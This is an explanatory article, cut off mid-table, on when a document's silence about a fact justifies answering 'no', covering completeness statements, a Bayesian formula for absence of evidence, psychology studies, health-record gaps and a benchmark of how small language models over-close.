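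Guaranteeing a complete answer to a question may take several completeness statements. Suppose a user asks for all films that Tarantino both directed and acted in. To check whether a source can answer completely, we take any film m that belongs in the answer. Then m is a film, Tarantino directed m, and Tarantino acted in m. If the source is complete for films that Tarantino directed, it must contain the first two facts. If it is also complete for the actors in those films, it must contain the third. Since m could be any film that belongs in the answer, the source's answer will include them all.

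In Darari and colleagues' example, DBpedia has only the statement about films that Tarantino directed, so the check fails. DBpedia did give an incomplete answer at the time, because it lacked the fact that Tarantino played Mr. Brown in *Reservoir Dogs*.

A statement that a source is complete depends on an expert who knows the subject, and it can go out of date. A source that is complete for Tarantino's films becomes incomplete when a new one comes out. Darari and colleagues suggest limiting the statement to a period, for example to Tarantino's films in 2010.

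A count can also show whether a list is complete. Razniewski and colleagues use a figure of 37 awards for Marie Curie, and their sample entry lists two of them, or about 5.4%. If an entry listed 37 correct awards, we would know that she had won no others.

### The containment rule

Min and colleagues combine completeness and scope in one condition. Let S(q) be the query scope and S(E) the scope that the evidence E covers. If the evidence does not mention a fact, "no" is justified only when

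E is complete for S(E), and S(q) ⊆ S(E)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". S(E) plays the part of the window of expertise.

They illustrate the rule with a fictional conference, MLConf 2024. The question is whether any paper, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The same titles appear in three versions of the evidence, and none contains the phrase:

| Source of the titles | Complete for its scope? | Contains the query scope? | Answer |
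|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search across all tracks | no | yes | unknown |
| Official index of all tracks | yes | yes | no |
| Official index of the main track | yes | no | unknown |

The main-track index is official and complete, but it leaves out workshop and demonstration papers, and one of those might have the phrase in its title. The index justifies a "no" to the narrower question of whether any main-track paper matches, so a system could report that none does and that it has not ruled out a match in the other tracks. The index of all tracks would also justify that narrower "no". A "yes" does not require a source that covers everything the question asks about, because one matching title in any of the three sources is enough.

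The scopes of a question and a source can also differ in less obvious ways. Min and colleagues distinguish mismatches of period, hierarchy, population and attribute. A register of fines since 2010 covers the wrong period for a question about the supplier's whole history. The main-track index is at the wrong level of the hierarchy. A complete list of side effects in adults covers the wrong population for a question about children, and a complete index of titles has the wrong attribute for a question about what the papers discuss. Comparing words is not enough to detect these mismatches, because a question and a source can both contain "MLConf 2024 papers" and still differ in scope.

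### Assuming that one value means all of them

If nobody has declared which parts of a source are complete, a program can guess. One simple guess is the partial completeness assumption: if the source lists at least one value of some property for a subject, it lists them all. If it lists none, the property stays unknown. (Some authors call this the local closed-world assumption, but it is a general guess, whereas a window of expertise is a declaration about a particular source.)

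The assumption works perfectly for birthplaces, since a person has only one. It is usually right for Nobel prizes because few laureates have won more than one, but it would wrongly rule out the chemistry prize missing from Marie Curie's sample entry. For awards in general, it would wrongly rule out 35 that she won.

The assumption that a source listing one value lists them all fails badly for children. Galárraga and colleagues found that, among people with at least one listed child, only 36% in YAGO and 15% in Wikidata had all their children listed. Treating everyone's list of children as complete, as the closed-world assumption does, was right more often, for 55% of people in YAGO and 54% in Wikidata. This is likely because most people in these collections have no child listed, and many of them have no children, so their empty lists are complete. People with one listed child often have another.

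Razniewski and colleagues write that the assumption often holds in knowledge bases, and that seems fair for properties that usually have a single value. In the same tests, it was right for 97% of the people with a listed citizenship in YAGO. But it could not help the purchasing manager. If the files mention no fine, the assumption doesn't settle whether the supplier has been fined. If they mention one, it rules out any others, although a supplier with one fine may well have more.

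### Predicting completeness from patterns

Galárraga and colleagues tested several other clues that a property of a subject is complete:

- The source lists at least two values, which is a good sign for parents.
- The subject is popular, meaning among the 5% with the most facts.
- The values have not changed between an old version of the source and a new one.
- The source records some other property. If it records a film's producer, for example, it probably records the director too.
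- The subject belongs to a telling class. A member of the class "living people" has no place of death to record.

They then used a program called AMIE to learn rules that combine these clues. One rule was that a person's record is incomplete if it gives a date of death but no place of death. Another was that the list of children is complete for anyone who is not an adult.

The program needed examples of complete and incomplete records. Some were easy to generate, since a person without a listed birthplace must have an incomplete record. For other properties, the researchers paid crowd workers to look for missing values on four web pages per subject. They used 80% of the examples for training and the rest for testing. The table gives the percentage of "complete" predictions that were correct for YAGO:

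| Property | Closed world | Partial completeness | Popular subjects | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 16 | 100 | 73 | 100 |
| Citizenship | 2 | 97 | 2 | 100 |
| Parents | 0 | 37 | not tested | 100 |
| Place of death | 43 | 100 | 97 | 96 |
| University | 80 | 70 | 89 | 77 |
| Children | 55 | 36 | 78 | 65 |
| Spouses | 38 | 84 | 66 | 29 |

A clue can score a high percentage and still rarely apply. Popularity identified at most 3% of the complete records for any property in YAGO, and partial completeness identified only 4% of the complete records for spouses. The learned rules found at least 96% for every property in the table. They did very well for properties with a fixed number of values or an informative class, but poorly for children and spouses. The survey by Razniewski and colleagues reports scores of 90% to 100% for every property except spouses. However, the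 original YAGO results include combined scores, which balance correct predictions against missed ones, of 78% for children and 87% for universities.

These figures are also only approximate. The researchers had 200 subjects checked for each property that needed crowd workers, and kept only the unanimous judgements, which were 55% of the total. A fifth of those were used for testing, or about 22 cases per property. The workers also marked a record as complete if they found nothing more on the four pages, which means they were inferring absence from a limited search.

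Another approach is to estimate how many items are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later making a second catch. The estimated total is M/r, where M is the number of marked fish and r is the share of the second catch that has marks. In an example from Razniewski and colleagues, 7 marked fish and a share of 40% give an estimate of about 17 for a pond that holds 18. Researchers have adapted this method to Wikidata by treating each edit as a catch, and their estimates approached the true total for five of the eight classes they tested.

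We could do the same with two searches for a supplier's fines. If the first search finds 10 fines, and half of the fines found by the second are among them, the estimated total is 20. But this requires the searches to be independent. Two searches that both miss notices with the word "penalty" will overlap heavily and make the collection look more complete than it is. If neither search finds any fines, there is no overlap to measure, so the method cannot show that the supplier has no fines.

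Even a good prediction of completeness makes a "no" only probable. With the learned rules for children, about one in three "complete" predictions was wrong. This does not mean that one in three of the resulting "no"s would be false, because a record that is missing one child still correctly omits everyone who is not that parent's child. The risk of a false "no" is highest when the question is about someone who is likely to be the missing child.

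### What carries over to ordinary documents

The containment rule applies to text as well as databases, but the scope and completeness of a document are usually harder to establish. Some topics have no clear boundary. Razniewski and colleagues note that nobody could list all of Albert Einstein's hobbies, because it isn't clear whether going for a walk counts as one. A question about whether a supplier has ever had "problems" is similarly vague, but a question about fines from a named agency has a definite scope.

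Text sometimes states a count that we can use to check whether a list is complete. Razniewski and colleagues describe a project that extracted the number of children for 86,200 people in Wikidata from sentences about them. Wikidata listed all the children for only 2.65% of these people.

More often, a reader has to infer completeness from the kind of document. An official register or a full index is usually meant to cover everything in its scope, while a news item, a digest or a page of search results is not. One document can contain both kinds of text. Min and colleagues used US drug labels, which have a full warnings and precautions section and a short "Highlights" section. A warning missing from the highlights may still be in the full section, so only the full section can show that the label does not include it.

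A RAG system can remove the signs a reader would use to judge whether a text is complete. It may pass on a piece of the warnings section without the heading that identifies it or the end that shows where it stops. It may also pass on twenty rows of a complete register because they resemble the question. Those rows do not cover the register's whole scope, even if a sentence elsewhere in the passages mentions an "official complete register". S(E) has to describe the text that the model receives.

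## When is silence in ordinary text evidence that something is false?

Most documents don't state that they are complete, so under the containment rule the answer to nearly every question about a fact they don't mention is "unknown". Readers usually infer more from the silence. If a forty-page report on a supplier's legal history mentions no fine, most people will think a fine less likely than before. They will conclude much less from the same silence in a news item about the supplier's new factory. Probability theory can express this difference.

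### A formula for silence

Let p be the probability, before anyone searched the files, that a regulator has fined the supplier. Let m be the probability that the files would mention a fine if there was one. Let r be the recall of the search, which here is the probability that it returns the mention if the files contain one.

If there was a fine, the search finds it with probability mr, so the chance of silence is 1 − mr. If there was no fine, and we assume that the files never report fines that did not happen, silence is certain. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

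P(true given silence) = p(1 − mr) / [p(1 − mr) + (1 − p)] = p(1 − mr) / (1 − pmr)

Suppose that half of 1,000 suppliers have had a fine, that the files mention 90% of fines, and that the search finds 90% of those mentioned (a recall of 0.9). The search then finds a fine for 405 of the 500 fined suppliers and misses 95. Since it also finds nothing for the 500 suppliers without a fine, 95 of the 595 suppliers with no result have had one, or about 16%. If the files mention only 20% of fines, the search misses 410 of the fined suppliers, and the share rises to 410 out of 910, or about 45%. Silence is therefore fairly strong evidence against a fine when the files mention most fines, but it barely lowers the probability from 50% when they mention few.

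The result also depends on the starting probability. With recall still at 0.9:

| Probability of a fine before the search | After silence, if the files mention 90% of fines | After silence, if they mention 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 16% | 45% |
| 90% | 63% | 88% |

If only 2% of suppliers have ever been fined, a given supplier very likely hasn't been, even when the files contain little information, but the search then adds almost no evidence. If 90% have been fined, a fine is still more likely than not even after a good search of good files finds no mention of one.

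Under the closed-world reading, m and r are both 1, and silence lowers any probability below 1 to zero. The open-world reading corresponds to either value being 0, which leaves the probability at p. Because the formula multiplies m by r, better searching cannot make up for files that mention few fines. When the files mention 20% of fines, a perfect search lowers the 45% only to 44%. A search with a recall of 0.3 leaves the probability at 42% even if the files mention 90% of fines.

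The formula leaves out explicit denials, and including them can reverse the result. Suppose the company asks every supplier to sign a declaration that no regulator has fined it. Of the suppliers without a fine, 95% sign, and none of the fined ones do. The files mention 20% of fines, and the search has a recall of 0.9 for both these mentions and the declarations. If it finds neither, the probability of a fine rises from 50% to about 85%.

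The formula also treats m and r as fixed and independent, though a small fine is probably both less likely to enter the files and harder to find there. If several documents mention the same fine, the search needs to return only one of them, so the chance of finding the fine is higher than r. The formula also assumes that the model notices a fine mentioned in the retrieved passages.

### Arguments from ignorance

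Philosophers since John Locke have called it a fallacy to argue that something is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. The usual example is the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved they don't. But scientists regularly argue that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, argued that the strength of other supposed fallacies, such as begging the question, also depends on their content.

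The same mathematics applies to a medical test. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, describe a test for whether a drug is toxic by two properties. Its sensitivity is the chance of a positive result if the drug is toxic, and its selectivity is the chance of a negative result if it isn't. A document search is a test of this kind with a sensitivity of mr, and if we set its selectivity to 1, their formula becomes the one above. On their account, the ghost argument is weak because we have no test that would reliably detect ghosts and because we thought ghosts unlikely to begin with.

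Their formula also shows why finding something is usually stronger evidence than finding nothing. Starting from a probability of 50%, this is true whenever selectivity is higher than sensitivity and the two add up to more than 100%. For example, with a selectivity of 95% and a sensitivity of 70%, a positive result makes it 93% likely that the drug is toxic, but a negative result makes it only 76% likely that it is safe. Searches for fines are probably similar, since false reports of a fine are much rarer than missing reports.

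Oaksford and Hahn tested whether people reason this way by showing them short dialogues in which one character tries to convince another, for example that a drug has no side effects. Participants found the argument more convincing when it cited 50 tests instead of one, when the listener already leaned towards the conclusion, and when the evidence was positive.

Hahn and colleagues repeated the study with 73 participants and four new topics, such as whether privatising public transport is beneficial. This time they varied the source of the evidence. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be:

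| What varied | Mean ratings |
|---|---|
| Reliable or unreliable source | 5.58 and 3.21 |
| Positive or negative evidence | 4.53 and 4.27 |
| Listener "fairly convinced" already, or only "sort of" believing | 4.47 and 4.32 |

The source mattered far more than whether the evidence was positive or negative.

In a second experiment, 72 students judged arguments about a library catalogue, a train timetable, a newspaper archive and hospital notes. Some had the same form as the argument about ghosts, that something is true because the source does not deny it. Hahn and colleagues use a staff picnic to explain when such an argument can be reasonable. The organiser reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. If nobody has replied yet, this is no evidence that he is coming, but if everyone has replied, he is coming. The more people have replied, the more confident the organiser should be that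 he is coming. As Hahn and colleagues expected, the students' ratings varied with the source. For the library catalogue, students were more convinced that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not list it as absent (6.16) than that it was absent because the catalogue did not list it as present (4.0).

Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017), in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, studied how people interpret events that have not happened. Such an event may be impossible, or it may be possible and not have happened yet. A fair die has about a 40% chance of showing no six in five rolls, but only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of showing none in fifty, so a fair die is a very poor explanation for the longer run. In two experiments, people's judgements about whether an absence was a coincidence or a real pattern were consistent with a simple Bayesian model of this reasoning.

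These experiments show that people adjust to the right factors, at least roughly, but not that they know the values of those factors for a given set of documents.

### "I would know it if it were true"

People apply the same reasoning to their own memory. *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge* (Collins, Warnock and colleagues, 1975), a study of how people answer geography questions, calls this the lack-of-knowledge inference. The researchers asked someone whether any South American country besides Venezuela had oil. "Not particularly," the person answered, adding that only Venezuela was making money from it. In their reconstruction, the person remembered no oil in the other countries, assumed that most countries do not produce any, and knew facts about each of them that were less important than oil. The person therefore concluded that they would have known if those countries had oil.

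The first assumption corresponds to a low p, and knowing lesser facts corresponds to a high m. But the answer was wrong, because other South American countries also made money from oil, though less than Venezuela. Someone who would certainly have heard of a huge oil industry may not have heard of a modest one. Similarly, a company's files might be almost certain to mention a fine of ten million euros but quite likely to omit one of 500 euros.

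Collins and colleagues built the inference from silence to falsehood into SCHOLAR, a program that taught geography through dialogue. When asked whether Guyana produces rubber, SCHOLAR compared how much information it had about Guyana's crops with how important rubber was to Peru and Colombia, which its data listed as producers. It answered "no" with more confidence the more information it had about Guyana and the more important rubber was to the other two countries.

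*Studies of inference from lack of knowledge* (Gentner and Collins, 1981) tested the idea on 14 students. In one scenario, a niece remembers seeing an oriole and a starling but not a robin. The students rated how likely it was that she had seen a robin and forgotten it, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). Some versions described her as knowing a lot about birds, and others as a five-year-old who knew very little. Some also replaced the robin with a wren, which is less memorable. For comparison, the students rated how likely the event was without being told that anyone had failed to remember it.

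Across ten such scenarios, failing to remember something lowered the average rating from 1.26 to −0.78. The rating fell from 2.39 to −0.97 for memorable things, but only from 0.12 to −0.59 for less memorable ones. The average was −1.46 when an expert failed to remember and −0.10 when a novice did. The students treated silence as stronger evidence when the person was more likely to have remembered the fact.

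It is less clear how people decide that they know enough about a subject. Gentner and Collins suspected that people judge by how many similar facts come to mind, but a second experiment ruled this out. Counting similar passages would be a poor guide for document searches too, because fifty passages about a supplier's deliveries do not make it more likely that the files would mention a fine if the supplier had received one.

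### What a speaker leaves out

If we ask a new colleague about family and she answers "I have a daughter, Anna, and a son, Ben", we infer that there is no third child. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by assuming that people in a conversation cooperate. *A Formalism and an Algorithm for Computing Pragmatic Inferences and Detecting Infelicities* lists the maxims Grice thought they follow. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. They should be relevant and not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for.

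The colleague knows how many children there are, and a cooperative speaker would have mentioned a third child because that would have been relevant. Since the colleague mentioned two, we infer that there are only two. This exhaustive reading of the list fails if any of its premises is false. A distant acquaintance might name two children without knowing about the third. A parent asked who needs collecting from school will name only the children at that school, because the question requires no more.

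Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, tested how the speaker's knowledge affects such inferences. They showed 95 students an application from James, who wanted to study mathematics at university, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him. Some then read a reference stating only that James was punctual and "always did his best to look smart". Ratings fell when the reference came from his maths teacher, but did not change reliably when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. When the teacher had already praised his mathematics, the remark about punctuality raised ratings.

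The maths teacher would have known whether James was good at mathematics, and would have wanted to mention it. In the formula, m is high for the teacher and low for the tutor. Harris and colleagues also asked the students how likely each referee was to mention James's ability if he had it, and if he didn't. The ratings they calculated from these answers correlated at 0.43 with the actual ratings, so the theory explains some of the differences between individuals but leaves many unexplained.

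Whether to read a document as exhaustive depends on the question its author was trying to answer, which may not be the user's question. Someone reporting on a supplier's legal history is in effect answering a question about fines, so if the report mentions none, that suggests there were none. A journalist writing about a new factory isn't answering that question and could leave out a fine without being uncooperative.

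Wording can also indicate whether a list is complete. "Their children, Anna and Ben" suggests a full list, whereas "their children include Anna and Ben" suggests a partial one, as do "such as" and "among others". Razniewski and colleagues include linguistic theories about completeness in conversation among the methods for automatically estimating how much of a topic a source covers. Such estimates could supply a value for m when nobody has declared a list complete, but they are only as reliable as the assumption that the author knew the whole list and meant to give it.

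Authors may also have reasons to keep quiet. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, asked 325 people to judge what to infer when a politician ignores a question about the effects of a tax reform. They varied whether the politician was the finance minister or a junior member of parliament, whether the question came in Parliament (where lying was illegal) or from a journalist in the street, and whether the question was about the reform improving the nation's wealth or worsening its debt.

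Participants became more inclined to think that the reform had failed when the politician ignored a question about either its success or its failure. The effects were larger for the minister and in Parliament. Young and colleagues explain this as a conflict between wanting people to believe something and not wanting to lie. Their model, using estimates from a separate group of 49 people, accounted for about 98% of the variation among the eight average judgements.

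A supplier's brochure wouldn't mention fines even if there had been some, so its silence is almost no evidence about them. But if the supplier leaves the question "Has any regulator ever fined you?" blank on a form, we have some reason to suspect a fine.

### Weak and strong "no" in health records

Health records are a hard case because they are detailed and official, yet a missing diagnosis may only mean that no doctor looked for the disease. In *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data*, Williams (2021) explains that researchers usually search for a diagnosis code and label the disease absent if they find none, a method Williams calls "looking for yes". The coded parts of a record rarely show that a doctor looked for a disease and did not find it, so "no disease" and "nobody checked" look the same. Williams calls the unchecked cases "hidden missingness".

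Williams therefore distinguishes a weak "no", which is a label of absence based on weak information, from a strong "no", based on strong information. If a patient has visited a clinic twice, both times for an injured ankle, the lack of a depression diagnosis is a weak "no". If a patient has seen the same family doctor forty times, it is a stronger one. (A strong "no" is different from strong negation, which requires proof that something is false. Even after forty visits, the "no" may rest only on a missing code.)

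To judge the strength of a "no", Williams looks at the patient's "opportunity for information", meaning the visits that could have produced a diagnosis. In a study of 79,354 people with type 2 diabetes, the number of usable visits ranged from 2 to 1,437, with a median of 22. Researchers often look back over only a fixed period, to treat all patients alike. Limiting the search to two years reduced the median to 4 visits and had these effects:

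| Condition | Patients with a record of it, all years | Last two years only | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 56,653 | 53,350 | 6% |
| Depression | 19,812 | 16,901 | 15% |
| Shortness of breath | 12,993 | 9,784 | 25% |
| Chest pain | 17,179 | 12,141 | 29% |

The shorter search wrongly marked 5,038 recorded histories of chest pain as "no". The problem was much smaller for high blood pressure, which doctors keep recording because it is lasting and easy to measure. Silence in the same record can therefore be fairly strong evidence against one condition and weak evidence against another.

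A long medical record is not enough by itself to show that a patient lacks a condition it doesn't mention. Ford, Rooney and colleagues (2020), in *Can the Use of Bayesian Analysis Methods Correct for Incompleteness*, note that diagnoses do not necessarily become more complete the longer a patient is registered with a practice. Patients may not seek help, a specialist's diagnosis may never reach the family doctor's files, and doctors may avoid recording a stigmatised condition or mention it only in free text.

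Ford and colleagues also collected studies that compared doctors' judgements or records with separate assessments of the same patients. In a pooled analysis of 36 studies, doctors had identified depression in only 36.4% of the patients who had it. They had also identified it in 16.3% of those who did not, which violates the formula's assumption that false facts go unmentioned. If 10% of patients have depression, these figures imply that a missing diagnosis lowers the probability of depression only from 10% to about 8%, so it is weak evidence against depression.

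### Can a probability replace "yes", "no" and "unknown"?

The main argument for giving a probability is that "unknown" covers too much. It applies to a fine that is 0.4% likely and to one that is 45% likely, though a purchasing manager might sign a contract in the first case and investigate in the second. Completeness is also all-or-nothing, and few ordinary documents are complete. A system that requires completeness discards real evidence, such as the silence of a thorough legal report.

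A probability also lets the user take account of the cost of mistakes. Suppose that a false "no" costs F, and that answering "unknown" when there was no fine costs U. If the probability of a fine is P, the expected cost of "no" is PF and that of "unknown" is (1 − P)U. "No" is then the cheaper answer when

P < U / (U + F)

If a false "no" is 99 times as harmful as a needless "unknown", the system should answer "no" only when the probability that the statement is true, despite the text's silence, is below 1%. A doctor asking about drug allergies and a clerk handling routine permits could use the same probability estimates with different thresholds.

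The numbers are hard to find. Ford and colleagues tried to correct for missing diagnoses by adding estimates of how often doctors miss them. In simulated data, where they knew the true rates, this brought the estimated links between diseases much closer to the truth. With real British records, they found it hard to obtain suitable rates, and the correction did not make their models more accurate at identifying patients with dementia. Williams considers the extent of hidden missingness impossible to quantify. If that is true of medical records, which researchers have studied for decades, we seem unlikely to find a reliable m for one company's supplier files.

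A single probability also does not show how it was reached. Suppose a search with a recall of 0.9 finds no mention of a fine. The probability of a fine is then about 1.6% whether it started at 2% and the files mention 20% of fines, or started at 8% and the files mention 90% of them. In the 2% case, the low figure is almost entirely due to the rarity of fines, while in the 8% case it is mostly due to the search finding nothing. A manager who asked what the files show would want to know which case applied. A bare percentage also does not help people form expectations about what the files should contain. Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues (2026) argue that noticing an absence depends on such expectations, and that interfaces rarely help people form them.

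An advantage of the labels is that a "no" from complete evidence does not depend on the prior. If a search covers all of a complete register and finds no fine, two people who disagree about how often regulators fine suppliers must still accept the same "no". Their answers can differ once m or r falls below 1.

It is therefore better to add a probability to the labels than to replace them with one. The system could answer that it is unclear from the files whether a regulator has fined the supplier, but that a fine seems unlikely because a detailed legal report from last year mentions none. The manager can then judge how much that report would have covered, which is often easier than judging a percentage.

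## Do language models answer "no" when the documents are silent?

Small language models often answer "no" when the documents don't settle the question, especially when the passage is a list on the right topic. The most detailed evidence comes from CROWN-QA, Min and colleagues' benchmark built around the containment rule. Two studies of claim checking show that models make this mistake less often when the passages are about something else. A study of hospital records suggests that even a larger model has trouble distinguishing what a record doesn't mention from what it rules out.

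### How CROWN-QA works

The main part of CROWN-QA consists of 2,500 pairs of test cases like the one about the fictional conference's master index and highlights digest. The two cases in a pair differ only in coverage, so the right answer is "no" for one and "unknown" for the other. A model that always answers "unknown" therefore gets half the cases wrong, as does one that always answers "no", whereas tests of abstention usually reward a model for declining to answer.

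The facts are invented, so a model can't answer from memory. They cover student records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal and policy rules, and catalogues such as conference proceedings.

In 1,250 of the pairs, the version that leaves the question open has only partial evidence. In the other 1,250, that version has complete evidence, but it covers the wrong scope, like the main-track index in the question about all tracks. Min and colleagues excluded mismatches that a model could spot from an obvious difference, such as two different years.

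A model could score well on a simple test of this kind by looking for the words "complete list". The pairs therefore express coverage in four ways:

- Explicit wording states that the list is complete.
- Paraphrased wording conveys the same thing less directly, for example by calling the source the official registry of all items of some kind.
- Implicit wording only names the type of source. A "master index", "system of record", "canonical register" or "definitive index" counts as complete. A "highlights digest", "activity feed", "update bulletin" or "briefing summary" counts as partial.
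- Misleading wording mentions a complete source prominently, but this does not establish that the facts on display cover the question.

Min and colleagues report the over-closure rate as a share of the cases where the right answer is "unknown", and the under-closure rate as a share of the cases where the right answer is "no". They also report paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right. A model that always gives the same answer has a paired accuracy of zero, and one that chooses between the two answers at random would score about 25%.

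### Results without a rule

They tested three small models: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, Google's Gemma-4-12B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. (B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.) In the simplest prompt, they asked whether the absence justified a negative answer and offered the two labels without explaining when to use each.

| Model | Over-closure | Under-closure | Paired accuracy |
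|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |

All three models over-closed more often than they under-closed. Gemma answered "no" almost nine times out of ten, which explains its tiny under-closure rate, and its paired accuracy was slightly below chance. Qwen and Haiku did noticeably better than chance but still failed on more than half of the pairs.

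These rates do not measure how often a company's assistant would give a false "no". The mix of cases is artificial, and even the simplest prompt contains a hint, because it includes the question of whether the absence justifies a negative answer. A user would just ask whether the conference published the paper. On the other hand, the models in the test had to choose a label, while an assistant that writes freely can truthfully reply only that the phrase is not among the titles it received.

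Partial evidence misled the models more than evidence with the wrong scope. Qwen answered "no" to both versions in 56.6% of the pairs with partial evidence and 14.6% of those with a scope mismatch. The figures were 67.9% and 13.3% for Haiku, and 97.9% and 53.9% for Gemma. The text of a mismatched source usually includes its scope, which can be compared with the question's, whereas a partial source may give no sign of its gaps except its name.

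### "Highlights digest" read as "master index"

The next table gives paired accuracy on the pairs with partial evidence. The first number in each cell is for the simplest prompt, and the second is for a prompt that included the rule (answer "no" only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question) and an instruction to reason step by step.

| How the text expresses coverage | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
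|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 45.4% → 94.9% | 38.0% → 100.0% | 3.8% → 99.4% |
| Paraphrased | 36.7% → 97.1% | 30.4% → 99.4% | 0.0% → 99.4% |
| Implicit | 12.5% → 8.7% | 9.3% → 15.1% | 0.0% → 6.4% |
| Misleading | 17.3% → 33.3% | 26.6% → 75.6% | 4.5% → 61.5% |

With the rule and some reasoning, all three models got almost all the pairs right when the text described its own coverage. They still did very poorly when only the type of source indicated the coverage.

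Nearly all the failures on implicit coverage were over-closure. Across the four main prompts, the models got the complete version right in 82.4% to 100% of cases, but the partial version in at most 27.9%. Under three of those prompts, Gemma got none of the 312 partial versions right. Success rates were low for all four kinds of partial source, ranging from 0% to 31.6%, so no single phrase was responsible for the failures.

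The right answers come from how Min and colleagues constructed the pairs, not from human readers. Most people would probably agree that a highlights digest leaves things out. They may be less likely to say the same of an "activity feed" in a student's record, so the right answer may be less certain in some of these cases. Still, doubtful labels could hardly explain a score of zero.

This weakness matters for RAG because ordinary documents rarely state how complete their coverage is. If a model treats a fact's absence from a newsletter like its absence from a complete register, a rule to answer "no" only when the source is complete won't help, because the model will wrongly classify the newsletter as complete.

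### What each prompt changed

Min and colleagues tried seven prompts. One was the simplest prompt, and two stated the rule. Another added that the model should answer "unknown" whenever it was unsure, and a fifth showed the model its first answer and asked the model to check it. The last two asked for what they call a certificate, in which the model filled in three fields instead of choosing a label: the scope of the question, the coverage of the evidence, and whether that coverage was complete for the question. Software then turned the last field into "no" or "unknown".

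Each cell gives the over-closure rate and then the under-closure rate, in per cent:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Rule | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule and step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule and "unknown" when unsure | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
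| Rule and second check | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
| Certificate | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
| Certificate and step-by-step reasoning | 24.6 / 4.0 | 17.6 / 6.6 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

Stating the rule raised paired accuracy for every model, from 42.8% to 60.0% for Qwen, from 47.6% to 67.1% for Haiku and from 23.2% to 50.5% for Gemma. Step-by-step reasoning raised it further, to 68.1% for Qwen, 79.8% for Haiku and 70.9% for Gemma.

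Some losses don't show in the totals. For Qwen, reasoning improved accuracy on complete evidence by 8.9 percentage points but lowered it by 11.1 points on scope mismatches. Haiku improved on both but lost 5.8 points on implicitly partial evidence. On partial evidence with misleading wording, adding reasoning to the certificate lowered accuracy by 29.8 points for Qwen and 37.2 for Haiku but raised it by 19.9 for Gemma.

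Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when unsure halved its over-closure but more than doubled its under-closure, so it got slightly fewer pairs right than with the rule alone. The same instruction raised Gemma's paired accuracy from 50.5% to 62.3%. We would expect both results if the instruction simply makes a model more reluctant to say "no", which helps a model that says "no" far too often but can harm one whose errors are more balanced.

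With the second check, Qwen changed many answers to "unknown", including many correct ones, while Gemma changed more of its answers to "no". Min and colleagues conclude that prompting redistributes the errors instead of removing them. That seems a little too pessimistic for explicit wording, where the rule and reasoning removed nearly all the errors, but it fits the results for implicit wording. The best result on implicitly partial evidence was 57.7%, for Qwen with the second check. Under that prompt, Qwen got only 53.8% of the matching complete versions right, and both versions right in only 14.4% of pairs.

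### Where the errors begin

The certificate shows what a model reported about the question and the evidence before it reached its answer. Min and colleagues compared the three fields with the facts used to construct each pair, and assigned every wrong answer to the earliest field that was wrong:

| Earliest wrong field | Qwen3.5-9B (858 errors) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (606 errors) | Gemma-4-12B (1,438 errors) |
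|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the question | 24.4% | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Coverage of the evidence | 50.1% | 45.4% | 72.0% |
| Final judgement | 25.5% | 30.7% | 1.3% |

Errors most often began with a wrong description of what the evidence covered. Gemma typically described a partial source as complete, and "no" follows from that description. It hardly ever described both scopes correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion, but Qwen did so in about a quarter of its errors and Haiku in about a third.

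The table counts each error once, under the earliest field that the model got wrong. An answer that misdescribed both the question and the evidence therefore appears only in the first row, so the evidence field was probably wrong more often than the table shows. The fields also contain only what the model wrote, and it may have reached its answer in some other way.

### Real proceedings and drug labels

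The other part of CROWN-QA uses real documents, with 266 sets of questions about conference proceedings from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, and 267 about US drug labels. In each set, the model is asked whether an exact phrase appears somewhere and is given three different extracts in turn, none of which contains the phrase.

One question is whether the warnings and precautions section of an atropine label contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The right answer is "no" if the model sees the full section, and "unknown" if it sees only the subsection on raised blood pressure or only the label's Highlights. For proceedings, the question covers two collections of papers, and the model sees all the titles from both, all those from one, or a selection from both.

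Since the three extracts contain different text, there is no strict pairing. The table shows how often the models were right about the proceedings:

| Model and prompt | All titles (right answer "no") | One collection (right answer "unknown") | Selection (right answer "unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, no rule | 35.0% | 93.6% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rule | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, certificate | 93.2% | 100.0% | 91.7% |
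| Claude Haiku 4.5, no rule | 62.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
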